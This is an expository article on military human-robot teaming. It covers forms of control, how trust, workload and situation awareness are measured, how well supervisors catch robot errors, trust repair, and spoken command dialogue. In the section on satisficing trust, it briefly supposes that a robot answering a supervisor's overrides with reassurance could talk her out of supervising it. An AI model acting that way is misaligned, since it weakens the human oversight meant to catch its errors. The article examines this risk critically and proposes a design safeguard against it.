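# Trust, cooperation and human supervision in military teams of soldiers and robots

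## Soldiers, robots and the person who supervises them

Armed forces now put ground robots, drones and other uncrewed vehicles into the same units as soldiers. The study of how they work together is called military human-robot interaction, and it draws on engineering, the psychology of automation and military doctrine. A mixed team is a unit in which people and robots share a task. The robots make errors, and a supervisor in the unit has to notice them, usually while doing another job and sometimes under fire. The supervisor sets a robot's goals, watches its work and steps in when needed.

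Suppose a squad leader must search a two-storey building that may hold enemy soldiers. She sends a tracked robot through the front door and two small drones to the upper windows. Her tablet shows three video feeds and a floor plan, and software marks each room on the plan "clear" or "occupied". After ten minutes the software marks a back room clear because the robot's camera shows only a heap of blankets, but a man is lying under them.

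Whether her soldiers walk into that room unprepared depends partly on how far she believes the marking (trust), how much else needs her attention (workload), and whether she knows that the robot looked in from the doorway and never went round the heap (situation awareness). Supervision quality, the outcome that matters, is whether she catches the error in time. Any of these can change without the others changing. What she can do about the error depends first on how she controls the machines.

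### Four forms of control

In direct steering, a soldier called the operator drives the robot continuously, interpreting what its cameras show and making every decision. Each vehicle takes most of one person's attention, so the squad leader would need two more people to help drive her three machines. Cameras also leave out information that operators need. An account from the Modern War Institute describes bomb-disposal work in which the robot's sensors gave operators too little sense of depth, and the team leader had to walk up to the device and disarm it by hand.

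With a person in the loop, the software does more of the work but cannot take a given action until someone approves it. For example, the robot drives itself to a locked door and waits for permission to blow it open. The squad leader now judges proposals, and the less time and information she has, the less reliable her approval is. Oliverio (2026) reports in *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* that the US Army tried such an arrangement at Fort Bragg in August 2026, with an anti-drone turret that needed human authorisation to act.

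Under supervisory control, or being "on the loop", the machine runs the task and carries on unless the supervisor intervenes. If she looks away, the robot marks the back room clear and moves on, whereas a robot that needed her approval would stop. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, a primer for US Army air defence, described how new technology was moving people out of moment-to-moment control and into this role. They thought the job quite different from an operator's, and admitted that in many settings nobody understood well what it involved or how to train people for it.

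Under autonomy without intervention, nobody steps in once the machine has started. The designers may have provided no way to do so, the radio link may be dead, or events may move too fast. People instead choose the task, the area and the limits beforehand, and find out afterwards what happened. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) gives the most commonly cited definition of autonomy for weapons, from the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, which describes a system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Because of the word "can", a weapon may fit this definition even with a supervisor watching it.

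The engineer Thomas Sheridan drew finer distinctions in a ten-level scale, which Hawley and colleagues reproduce. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers options, narrows them down or suggests one. At level 5 it acts if the person approves, which is the in-the-loop case, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action. At level 7 it acts and then always informs the person, at level 8 it informs the person only on request, and at level 9 it decides whether to inform anyone. At level 10 it ignores the person. Supervisory control fits levels 6 and 7 best, because a supervisor can hardly correct an action without learning of it.

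A single robot can operate at several levels at once. A drone may fly its own route at level 7 but wait for approval at level 5 before it drops anything. The level can also change during a task, sometimes without anyone choosing to change it.

### What armies use in 2026

Most ground robots at war are still remote-controlled, with autonomy so far limited to particular jobs such as highlighting enemy positions on a screen, according to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026). Their use has nevertheless grown very fast. Ukraine's ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to defence ministry figures in Farrell (2026), *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, and almost every Ukrainian brigade now has a robot company or battalion. The great majority of these missions are supply runs;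 the rest include evacuating the wounded, laying and clearing mines, reconnaissance and attack. The manufacturer Tencore told Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles*, that very few of its vehicles fight, though combat missions increase every month. Russia also fields ground robots, but how many is unclear. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, reports both this claim and a separate Ukrainian General Staff tally of 3,213 since 2022. The United States is mostly still experimenting. Its Fort Bragg trial combined autonomous trucks, robots for breaching obstacles and drone swarms, and on 1 October, Oliverio reports, the acting Army secretary ordered the creation of a command for autonomous systems. In August, however, the same army was winding down an experimental drone and robot battalion of about 600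 soldiers, according to TechRadar's *US Army is phasing out its futuristic drone and robot assault battalion*. Air forces are also developing uncrewed "wingmen" to fly with crewed fighters.

Steering a robot remotely protects its operator, who survives if a shell destroys the machine, but RAND notes that remote control does not drastically reduce the number of people an army needs. To use more robots with the same number of soldiers, an army has to move from steering them towards supervising them, and it then needs to know how well people supervise.

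### Measuring trust, workload and situation awareness

Most researchers follow John Lee and Katrina See in defining trust as the attitude that a machine will help a person reach a goal in an uncertain situation where that person could be harmed. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) stress that trust has no role without both uncertainty and risk. They also distinguish this attitude from the person's opinion of the machine's qualities, such as its ability, and from the act of relying on the machine, both of which people easily confuse with trust.

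Most studies measure trust by questionnaire. A common one has twelve items, and *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a newer version with only three. Scores on both changed when experimenters varied how trustworthy the system was, which is a minimum requirement for a trust scale. Other researchers infer trust from behaviour, such as how often people accept a machine's advice or hand it a task. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that the same act can come from opposite attitudes. For example, the squad leader may send the robot in first because she trusts it, or because she has no soldier to spare.

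Body signals are a third way to measure trust. *Trust in automated vehicles* lists eye tracking, skin conductance and brain recordings among the frequently used measures. These can be recorded continuously, whereas a questionnaire interrupts the work. But they usually need special hardware, as *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* notes, and their meaning depends on the setting. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* reports that lower skin conductance, a sign of calm, goes with higher trust. A soldier under fire, though, sweats for reasons unrelated to the robot, so this measure seems unlikely to work outside the laboratory.

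Workload is how much of a person's mental and physical capacity a task uses. The standard questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance (a poor performance gets a high number). They then go through all fifteen possible pairs of these and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times a person picks an item, from 0 to 5, is its weight:

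overall workload = (sum of each rating × its weight) / 15

Suppose the squad leader rates mental demand 80, time pressure 70, effort 60, frustration 40, performance 30 and physical demand 10, with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Her score is 970 / 15, or about 65. Many researchers skip the weights and take the plain average, which here would be 48, so scores from the two versions should not be compared. Either way, the score covers the whole task, so twenty quiet minutes can hide the thirty seconds when she had to attend to all three machines at once. Experimenters therefore often add a small second task and watch for moments when performance on it collapses, or they record heart rate and pupil size.

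Hawley and colleagues cite Mica Endsley's definition of situation awareness, which has three parts: perceiving what is around, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. In Endsley's test for it, the experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks the person questions, such as which rooms the robot has not entered or which drone will run out of battery first. The experimenter then checks the answers against the simulator's record. This gives much better evidence than asking people how aware they felt, but it requires a simulator and cannot be done in combat. Eye tracking can help where this test can't be used. It can show that a squad leader looked at the back room on her screen, but not that she understood what she saw.

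### Counting the errors a supervisor catches

Supervision quality is how often, how fast and how correctly a supervisor detects and corrects a machine's errors without disturbing its correct work. To score it, an experimenter has to know where the errors are, and usually plants them. One number will not do. Imagine a robot that marks 100 rooms and gets 10 wrong, and two supervisors who can each reverse any marking:

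| | Accepts every marking | Checks and sometimes overrules |
|---|---|---|
| Robot errors caught, of 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Correct markings overruled, of 90 | 0 | 9 |
| Agreement with the robot | 100% | 83% |
| Final markings correct, of 100 | 90 | 89 |

The person who did nothing scored one point higher on final accuracy. A researcher who reported only that figure, or only the rate of agreement, would miss that one of these people was supervising and the other was not. A commander's choice between them should depend on how much harm each kind of error does and on speed, since a correction is useless if it arrives after the soldiers have entered the room.

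Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, draw the same distinction for people who take advice from AI systems. They define over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice, so appropriate reliance requires telling right advice from wrong. Their review found only 22 studies that measured this objectively, and 20 of those used novices. Because the review covers advice rather than robots, it supports the reasoning behind the measure more than any particular figure for soldiers.

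The supervisor who accepts every marking might well give the robot a high trust rating, and that rating would not show the ten missed errors. Trust ratings also do not reliably predict behaviour. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites one study in which stated trust and behaviour were closely related and others in which they diverged, including an experiment with a conversational bot where the result was described as a "trust reliance paradox". In the earlier work that *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reviews, a general disposition to trust did not predict how people relied on AI assistance either.

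Where trust does predict behaviour, it may predict weaker supervision. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* includes reduced oversight among the behaviours that researchers count as signs of trust. A new display that raises trust on such a measure may simply have led people to check less. Checking less is fine if the robot is reliable and dangerous if it is not, which is why researchers speak of calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the machine's actual reliability. A low trust rating is not proof of good supervision either, since a suspicious supervisor may overrule good work or stare at one robot while another drives into a ditch.

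### What war adds

Some knowledge from civilian robotics carries over to armies almost unchanged. Hepworth and colleagues give the example of searching a field for weeds, which resembles military surveillance. Other knowledge does not carry over, and their example is a surgical robot that has to work in a military hospital with a weak, delayed signal.

The most obvious difference is that a military robot faces an enemy who tries to fool it. A warehouse robot misreads a shelf because of dust or bad light, and its error rate last month is a fair guide to this month's. An opponent studies a military robot to find out what it gets wrong, then uses decoys, camouflage or a man hidden under blankets to cause more of those errors. If a supervisor has seen the robot mark a hundred rooms correctly when nobody was trying to deceive it, she knows much less than she thinks about how reliable its markings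 will be against an enemy.

Communication links can also fail. RAND explains that jamming, weather and terrain all interrupt radio, and that a fibre-optic cable can't be jammed but limits the robot's range and can snap. One Ukrainian officer cited by the Lowy Institute said that in some conditions robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five because of Russian drones and rough ground. A connection can also be lost without enemy action. On 14 October 2026 Ukrainian soldiers began reporting restrictions on Starshield, the military satellite network that keeps them in contact with fast-moving drones. According to Meduza's *Ukrainian troops lost Starlink access for a day* (2026), service was back the next morning; Elon Musk, whose company operates the satellites, said the US government controlled the system, and the White House denied any part in the outage. A lost link changes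 the squad leader's form of control whether or not she wants it to. A robot she was steering directly stops where it is, perhaps in a doorway her soldiers need, while one under supervisory control may go on working with nobody watching.

The supervisor's physical and mental state also matters. Hepworth and colleagues list injury, impaired senses and drained mental resources among the things that alter behaviour in war. Rested volunteers in a quiet room have none of these problems, so their scores are probably an upper limit on how well a frightened, sleep-deprived soldier would perform.

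Her mistakes can also kill, whether she wrongly accepts a marking or wrongly overrules one. If she accepts "clear" for the room with the hidden man, she may lose a soldier. If she wrongly changes "clear" to "occupied" and her squad throws in a grenade, a family sheltering there may die. The careful supervisor in the table could therefore do harm by overruling nine correct markings.

Finally, she works within a chain of command. Many Western armies follow mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. The squad leader has to turn that intent into goals for machines, and she is responsible for the outcome. Some writers now discuss this duty as meaningful human control or command. She may also be killed halfway through the search. Whoever picks up her tablet then has to work out what she told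 three robots to do, which rooms she had checked herself, and which markings she had accepted without checking.

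## How trust in a robot forms, fails and is repaired

A squad leader with three robots in a building cannot watch all of them, so she decides which to leave alone based largely on how much she trusts each one. Lee and See wrote in *Trust in automation* (2004) that trust "supplants supervision when direct observation becomes impractical". Whether she can safely leave a robot unwatched depends on what her trust is based on.

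### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort the information behind trust into three kinds. Performance is what the machine does, including its past reliability. Process is how it works and whether that suits the situation. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether people are using it for that job.

The performance of the robot that marked the back room clear might be 95 correct markings out of the last 100. Its process is to judge a room by what the camera shows from the doorway. Its purpose might be to find people who are standing or walking, because the designers never considered people in hiding. A squad leader who knows only the robot's record has no reason to doubt the marking. If she also knows the process, the heap of blankets should worry her, and if she knows the purpose, she may decide not to rely on the robot for ambushes.

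People also infer one kind of information from another, for example by guessing how a machine works from watching it succeed. According to Lee and See, trust based on a single kind of information tends to be more fragile than trust based on several. Much of their evidence comes from trust between people, where "purpose" means another person's motives. A robot's purpose is only what its designers intended, so the comparison between people and robots is looser for purpose than for performance.

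Lee and See's account also helps explain why trust ratings predict behaviour unevenly. Beliefs about a machine shape trust in it, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and people act on that intention only if circumstances allow. For example, a soldier who trusts a robot may still not use it because there is no time to set it up.

### Trust that varies with the ground

Overtrust leads people to rely on a machine when they shouldn't, and too little trust leads them to reject one that would help. Lee and See refine the idea of calibrated trust by adding resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability, so it is poor if a robot gets much worse and trust barely changes. Specificity is how far trust applies to a particular function, place and moment rather than to the machine as a whole.

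Suppose a robot finds safe routes 90% of the time in open ground and 60% of the time in rubble. A soldier who has used it equally often in both expects it to be right 75% of the time in either. If a researcher asked her how reliable the robot was, her answer would match its average. But she undertrusts it by 15 points in open ground and overtrusts it by 15 points in rubble. If she had learned to use it on an open training area, she might expect it to be right 90% of the time in rubble too, and overtrust it there by 30 points.

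To see what this costs, imagine 200 routes, half of them in each kind of ground. Ten of the routes in open ground are unsafe, and 40 of those in rubble. She has time to send a drone ahead on 100 routes, and the drone always spots a danger. Since she trusts the robot equally everywhere, she splits the checks equally:

| | Checks split equally | All checks in rubble |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe routes caught in open ground, of 10 | 5 | 0 |
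| Unsafe routes caught in rubble, of 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Unsafe routes her soldiers walk, of 50 | 25 | 10 |

With the same robot and the same number of checks, her soldiers walk 15 more dangerous routes because her trust does not change with the terrain.

She may still have reason to use the robot in rubble. If soldiers finding their own way there choose a safe route only half the time, the robot's 60% is an improvement. With calibrated trust, she knows how often to expect a failure, but whether to use the robot also depends on the alternative and on what a failure would do. The harder problem is getting the 60% figure, which someone must already have measured, ideally in similar rubble.

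### Robot, person or setting

Researchers have asked whether the robot, the person using it or the setting affects trust most. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, pooled evidence from studies published between 1996 and 2010, when robots were far less capable than today's. They used two measures. The correlation r runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely trust varies with a given factor. The effect size d comes from experiments and is the difference in average trust between two groups divided by the spread of the scores. They followed the convention that a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

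| Factor | r (number of studies) | d (number of studies) |
|---|---|---|
| All factors together | 0.26 (10) | 0.71 (11) |
| Robot | 0.24 (8) | 0.67 (8) |
| Robot's performance, such as reliability | 0.34 (5) | 0.71 (2) |
| Robot's attributes, such as personality and closeness | 0.03 (5) | 0.47 (8) |
| Person | 0.09 (7) | −0.02 (2) |
| Setting, including task and team | 0.11 (4) | 0.47 (5) |

The robot mattered more to trust than the person or the setting, and its performance mattered most, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The d of 0.71 for performance comes from only two studies, although their results were close. The two experiments on the person disagreed: one found an effect of 0.01 and the other −0.88. Their reported average of −0.02 is hard to explain unless the second was given almost no weight. The article is also inconsistent about the setting. Its text describes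 the correlation with trust as possibly zero, but its table gives a range from 0.02 to 0.20, which excludes zero.

Hancock and colleagues warn that the analysis does not show that the person is unimportant. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which the automation's reliability stayed constant. People who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while people who scored low detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest investigating whether this is because trusting people are better at adjusting their trust. At the least, an army should not select supervisors for being suspicious of automation.

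*Evolving Trust in Robots* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2021) expanded the 2011 analysis with newer studies. The bigger pool helps with the small numbers, but the 2011 analysis had another weakness in that nearly all the researchers had measured trust with one questionnaire, given after people had dealt with a robot. The effect sizes therefore show what raises stated trust, but not whether the trust was deserved.

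Soldiers' experience with robots varied just as much. Hancock and colleagues describe a bomb-disposal unit that named its robot Sgt. Talon and awarded it Purple Hearts, the American medal for the wounded. They also describe SWORD, an armed robot that the US Army sent to Iraq in 2007. Malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly, and soldiers trusted it so little that they never used it in the field.

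### After an error

People can slowly come to trust a robot as they watch it succeed, then lose that trust suddenly. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) describes an experiment in which 22 people took turns searching an area of about 200 square metres with two wheeled robots that they could call over to help. In one condition, the experimenters cut communication and the robots stopped responding. One participant said that in a real gas leak "I'd be dead", and that after such a breach "there is no trust".

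Designers have tried to repair trust by having the robot send a message after its mistake. Webb and Hunt summarise a 2022 review of this work by Esterwood and Robert, who found mixed results for all the common types of message. The examples in this table imagine what the search robot might send after missing the man under the blankets:

| Repair | Possible message | What the review found |
|---|---|---|
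| Apology | "Sorry, I marked that room wrongly." | Works better soon after the error, and less well as time passes |
| Explanation | "My camera could not see behind the blankets." | Varying success, and less when the error was severe |
| Denial | "The room was clear when I marked it." | Varying success |
| Promise | "From now on I will go round obstacles." | Inconsistent by itself; researchers often test it together with an apology or explanation |

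None of the four was better than the others. The finding about severe errors is discouraging for armies, since a soldier may die because of a wrong marking.

Successfully repairing trust can do harm. Suppose the soldier in the rubble trusts her robot at 75%, and one bad route lowers that to 60%, which happens to match the robot's reliability in rubble. An apology that restores her trust to 75% makes her a worse supervisor there, although an experiment that measured only trust would count it as a success. Repair makes sense when trust has fallen below the robot's reliability, for instance after a single failure in open ground.

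If the goal is calibrated trust, explanation looks better than its record suggests. If the squad leader learns that the camera could not see behind the blankets, she knows which other markings to doubt, but she learns nothing about the next room from an apology. A promise is useful only if the software has really changed, and a denial only if it is true. Explanation also has limits. In research on displays, showing people a robot's reasoning did not prevent them from losing confidence after errors.

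### Enough trust for the task

Webb and Hunt think that research has concentrated too much on restoring trust after it is damaged. They argue that a team needs enough trust for the task at hand, and that this amount changes during a mission. They call this "satisficing" trust, from a word that means settling for what is good enough.

Under their proposal, software continually estimates how much each person trusts each robot, using signs such as how often people intervene or hand over a task. The team then compares this estimate with the level of trust the task requires. If trust falls short, the robot can try to raise it, or the team can lower the requirement by giving a person more control. An unreliable drone flying near civilians would switch to closer human control, while a slow rover mapping an empty building could carry on alone. When people trust a robot more than its abilities justify,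 a warning about its limits can reduce their trust.

Lowering the amount of trust required is the best idea in the proposal. After the robot has missed the man under the blankets, the squad leader can let it keep driving and filming, and send a soldier to confirm each room before anyone calls it clear. The robot remains useful, and nobody has to persuade her to trust its markings more than they deserve. But more control takes more attention, and she will often need it when things are going wrong and she is busiest. If all three machines hand decisions back to her during a firefight, she may have to ignore two of them.

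A soldier's trust can also meet the required level without being justified. Suppose the team decides that following the robot through rubble requires trust of 70%, and the soldier's trust is 75%, but the robot is right only 60% of the time. A system that checks only whether trust is too low would do nothing. Warnings could correct this, but only if a measurement of the robot's reliability in rubble triggers them.

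Webb and Hunt list closer monitoring and more manual overrides among the signs of falling trust that could prompt a robot to try to rebuild it. But a good supervisor does both when a robot begins to make mistakes. If the robot responds by reassuring her, it may talk her out of supervising it. Designers could avoid this by having the robot first check whether the overrides were correct, and try to rebuild trust only if they were not.

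### Estimating trust from moment to moment

Any scheme of this kind needs a running estimate of trust that does not interrupt people with questionnaires. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, built one from a search game with 51 volunteers. Each supervised a simulated formation of robots looking for 30 survivors in a square 50 kilometres across, and could widen the formation to make it faster or narrow it to make it better at confirming survivors. Volunteers also solved subtraction problems at the same time. They reported every rise or fall in their trust in steps of five percentage points, and the game paused if 45 seconds passed without a report.

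The model starts from a trust questionnaire and then updates at each step:

next trust = A × current trust + B × performance + G

Performance is the rate at which the robots have recently found survivors, minus a benchmark that depends on their average rate since the start. A sets how much of the current trust carries over, B sets how strongly trust responds to performance, and G is a constant that raises or lowers trust. All three take one set of values when the recent rate is below the benchmark and another when it is at or above it, so trust can fall faster than it rises. Extra rules keep trust between 0 and 100%.

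Williams and colleagues sorted people into three groups by their values of A. They called about 59% "ambivalent", 33% "pessimistic" (quick to lose trust and slow to regain it) and 8%, or about four people, "optimistic". In the ambivalent group, B was 24.2 when performance was poor and 8.9 when it was good, so a shortfall lowered trust nearly three times as much as an equal surplus raised it. Oddly, B was negative in both conditions for the pessimistic group, which taken literally means that better performance lowered their trust. Perhaps they were reacting to something the model leaves out.

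Williams and colleagues tested the model by fitting it to each person's first full session and using it to predict the second. They compared versions by their worst error. A single set of values for everybody did worse than personal ones, and the pessimistic and optimistic group versions did better than both. They suggest that the personal versions had fitted quirks of the first session. But a group of four is also less likely than the full sample to include somebody unpredictable, which by itself tends to make the worst error smaller. The researchers did not compare any version with the simple guess that trust stays where it started, so it is unclear how much the model improves on that guess.

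If the method works outside a game, it could spare soldiers many questions about their trust. But it would estimate only the trust they would report, and a commander could not tell from an estimate of 80% whether that is too high.

### The Wingman gunnery study

The US Army tried a wider set of measures with cadets from its academy at West Point. Wingman was a project to develop an armed robot vehicle that a crew controls from a second vehicle. Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2020), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, ran the real vehicle's software on a virtual gunnery range. One cadet managed the robot's driving and another managed its weapon. Both could leave part of the work to the software, but a cadet always decided whether to fire. A retired master gunner from the research team played the commander, and the computer simulated the other two crew members.

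The researchers recruited 48 cadets, but absences, technical faults and lack of time left 24, in 12 pairs. After five minutes of training and a practice run, each pair fought five engagements in which the targets stayed up for 100 seconds, then five more at the Army's standard of 50 seconds. The researchers scored the shooting on the Army's official sheet and gave out questionnaires on trust, stress and workload. They also timed the crews from audio recordings, analysed facial expressions on video, and recorded heart rate and skin conductance with a wristband.

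Halving the time did not lower the scores, which averaged 61 out of 100 in the first exercise and 65 in the second, both below the 70 needed for an engagement to qualify. Reported mental demand fell from 44 to 35, probably because the cadets were learning. Average ratings of readiness, confidence and trust were mostly between 5.3 and 5.8 out of 7. Trust in the weapon's autonomy was lower, at 4.4 among the cadets who operated the weapon and 4.6 among those who drove.

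Crews that hit targets faster in the second exercise also trusted the weapon's autonomy more, with a correlation of −0.63 between hit time and trust. Schaefer and colleagues call this significant, but their p-value of 0.060 is above the usual limit of 0.05. A correlation of that size among 12 crews would normally give a p-value of about 0.03, so one of the figures may be a misprint. They infer that crews trusted the weapon more because they had used it effectively, which would agree with the 2011 meta-analysis. It is equally possible that cadets who trusted the automatic aiming relied on it more and so fired sooner.

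The body signals were hard to use. The researchers trained software to tell from three seconds of wristband data whether a cadet was engaging a target. The best version was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and it relied on the movement of the weapon operator's wrist rather than on heart rate or skin conductance. Since the wristband data could barely show whether someone was shooting, they seem unlikely to show how much that person trusts the gun.

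The evidence of team cohesion is also weak. The report treats correlations between questionnaire items as a sign that crew members were cohesive, but its table correlates items within each role. The table shows that a cadet who felt ready also tended to feel confident, which is little evidence of whether two cadets agreed. Every pair did the exercises in the same order, so nobody can separate the effect of practice from that of the shorter time limit.

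The study's biggest gap is that the researchers did not vary the robot's reliability or plant errors for the cadets to catch, so it cannot show whether the cadets' trust was calibrated or how well they supervised. The Army Research Laboratory was less cautious in its publicity. The headline, *Research suggests Soldiers, AI are trusting one another* (2020), refers to the 24 cadets as soldiers and suggests that the software trusted them, which nobody had measured.

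### Measuring trust among soldiers

In 2023 the US Defense Department set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, partly to get beyond studies of this kind. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe the Army's share of the center's work, which covers armed machines. They gathered questionnaires, interviews and recordings from 114 soldiers at six events, ranging from a table-top wargame to live firing with an armed four-legged robot. At a three-week exercise, soldiers wore audio recorders and body cameras while they planned and fought mock battles.

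The researchers also wrote a new questionnaire, because the existing ones were based mainly on answers from civilians or from young service members with little field experience. It asks soldiers to choose between the AI and a "battle buddy" for jobs such as giving covering fire or not shooting their own side. The team then ran a factor analysis, which looks for sets of questions whose answers rise and fall together. Three sets made sense. They covered whether the machine follows the plan, whether it is dangerous, and how it compares with a soldier. The fourth contained favourable statements about trust, but the answers ran in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version of the questionnaire may not measure trust clearly, and suspected that some of the questions had confused people.

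The researchers have not yet published trust scores from the six events. One of the live-fire trials had the design needed to study calibration. Three groups of soldiers used drones that drop munitions, and the drones' level of success differed for each group, so the researchers could have seen whether trust followed performance. The trial ended early, after all three drones broke.

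## Spoken commands, dialogue and reports between soldiers and robots

Soldiers direct each other mostly by talking, and armies would like them to direct robots the same way. The U.S. Army's *Army, ASU publish human-autonomy communication tips* (2021) gives the example of telling a robot to "take that gear up the hill and wait an hour" instead of using buttons and switches. A soldier who gives orders by voice can keep her hands on her rifle and her eyes on the street. But she also has a new kind of error to catch, because a robot that has misunderstood an order can look exactly like one carrying it out.

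### One order, from speech to report

The Army Research Laboratory has released a large collection of conversations in which people gave spoken orders to a distant robot. *SCOUT* (Lukin, Bonial and colleagues, 2024) describes the collection. The person giving orders, called the commander, had a map that grew as the robot's laser scanner swept the building. The experiment assumed a weak radio link, so there was no live video, but the commander could ask for photographs. In an order that the paper reproduces in full, a commander told the robot to go through the doorway, turn 180 degrees to the right and take a picture. The exchange took 81 seconds.

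Before a robot can follow a spoken command, software has to turn the sound into words. In one experiment, it turned "turn right 45 degrees" into "turn right for you to grieve". An error like that is easy to catch because it makes no sense, but if the software transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", the order is still valid and the error is harder to catch. In AFCEA's *Assessing Communications of Humans and Autonomous Systems*, the Army researcher Anthony Baker explains that speech recognition works best with one person speaking clearly in a quiet room. A military vehicle is loud, and its crew use jargon and talk over each other. Noise in war zones is typically above 90 decibels, and frightened people shout and swallow words.

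The software then has to match the words to objects and places. If the robot can see several doorways, the software must work out which one on the map "the doorway" refers to. The meaning of words such as "left" depends on which way the speaker imagines the robot is facing. Under stress, people also say "that one" and point, which is useless if the robot is in another building. In smoke or darkness, the robot may not detect the object at all.

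About 24 seconds after beginning to speak, the commander received a message saying there was more than one doorway and asking about the one on the robot's left. The commander confirmed it within two seconds. In a firefight, though, the commander might not notice such a question, or a broken link might stop it from arriving. Designers have to decide in advance what the robot does when nobody answers. It may get stuck in the open if it waits or enter the wrong room if it guesses.

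The order next became a three-step plan: move to the doorway between the foyer and the kitchen, turn around, and send an image. A plan can match every word of an order and still be bad, for instance if the route crosses a squad's line of fire. The commander could have caught such a mistake only by seeing the plan, but nobody sent it. The commander received the messages "processing" and then "moving", neither of which named the kitchen. Soldiers repeat important orders back over the radio so that mistakes can be caught. Reading back the plan would have taken a few more seconds, and a short text message can get through on a link too weak for a photograph.

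The robot started moving a minute after the order began, and 20 seconds later the commander received a picture and the message "done, sent". "Done" meant only that the robot had finished the three steps. The picture was better evidence because it could show whether the robot was in the right place. If the link had failed while the robot was on its way, the commander would have received neither and could not have told whether the robot was stuck or had finished.

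### Hidden people in place of software

Two hidden experimenters, rather than software, interpreted that order and controlled the robot. Researchers call this method "Wizard of Oz". It shows how people would talk to a robot that understood them before anyone has built one, and it produces examples for training the software. Marge, Bonial and colleagues (2017), in *Applying the Wizard-of-Oz Technique to Multimodal Human-Robot Dialogue*, split the job because a single wizard would have had to make every decision. One person listened to the commander, asked for clarification and passed simplified instructions to the other, who drove the robot with a joystick.

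In four experiments, 93 commanders used a robot to search a house-like building and count things such as doorways, shovels and shoes. They produced 278 dialogues of about 20 minutes each. In the first experiment, a hidden experimenter typed every reply. In the second, buttons with ready-made replies made responding faster, and commanders gave more instructions and had more of them carried out. The third experiment used a simulated copy of the building. In the fourth, software replaced the experimenter who handled the conversation, but a person still drove the robot.

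| 30 dialogues from each experiment | 1: typed replies | 2: buttons | 3: buttons, simulation | 4: software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words commanders spoke | 9,883 | 10,923 | 11,453 | 10,633 |
| Different words they used | 738 | 661 | 675 | 320 |
| Words sent back to them | 5,550 | 10,923 | 10,485 | 24,253 |

Commanders talked as much to the software as those in the earlier experiments had to the hidden person, but used less than half the vocabulary. Lukin and colleagues suspect that people switched to simple terms because the software kept misunderstanding them, which would also explain why the software sent so many more words. It got 25% of words wrong. If those errors were random, only about a quarter of five-word orders would have been error-free, but errors tend to cluster, so the true share was probably higher.

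The software chose the correct response 61% to 75% of the time on recorded dialogues, depending on how the researchers trained it. More than half of its wrong responses would still have moved the task forward. But some of these differed slightly from the correct turn or distance, which could kill someone near a mine, though it is harmless in an empty house.

In earlier analyses of the recordings, members of the same team found that commanders gave longer orders, with more parts, as time passed and their trust grew. They also switched from distances ("move forward five feet") to landmarks ("move to the door in front of you"). The extra trust was deserved because a person was controlling the robot, but similar trust in software could lead people to give the orders it is most likely to get wrong.

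The laboratory and the University of Southern California also developed the Joint Understanding and Dialogue Interface, or JUDI. According to Biometric Update's *military takes robot interaction to the next damn level*, JUDI uses statistical classification to work out what a soldier intends, while assistants such as Alexa depend on a connection to cloud services. Route Fifty's *Conversational AI eases soldier-robot teaming* (2020) says it was designed for places where data are sparse and connections unreliable. Running the software on the robot partly solves the problem of a weak connection, but the soldier's voice still has to reach the robot.

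Even when speech works, it can be slower than manual control. Pettitt and colleagues had 21 enlisted soldiers drive a robot round a course by voice or with a wrist-worn mouse, according to the synopsis of their Army report at the bookseller Blackwell's. Voice control was slower because soldiers had to repeat commands. In another Army trial, speech was faster and less demanding than manual control for tasks that otherwise required working through menus. The difference makes sense because one phrase can replace several menu choices, while steering requires constant small corrections.

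### Who has the last word

The way a robot answers can also affect a person's other work. In *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming*, Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues (2022) tested two styles of dialogue in a simulated cordon and search, in which some soldiers seal off an area while others search it. The 32 participants were civilians with an average age of 20, recruited through a Florida university. The dialogue was text on a screen, so the results may not fully apply to speech.

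The robot searched a building while the participant watched the road outside and reported people and vehicles. When somebody entered the area, the robot displayed its guess about who the person was and what they were doing. The participant either confirmed the guess or chose a correction from three options. The exchange ended there for the 15 people assigned the "directive" style, while for the 17 assigned the "non-directive" style, the robot then stated whether it agreed. Both labels come from research on human conversation. Each participant worked once in light traffic, with something appearing every ten seconds, and once in heavy traffic, with something appearing every five.

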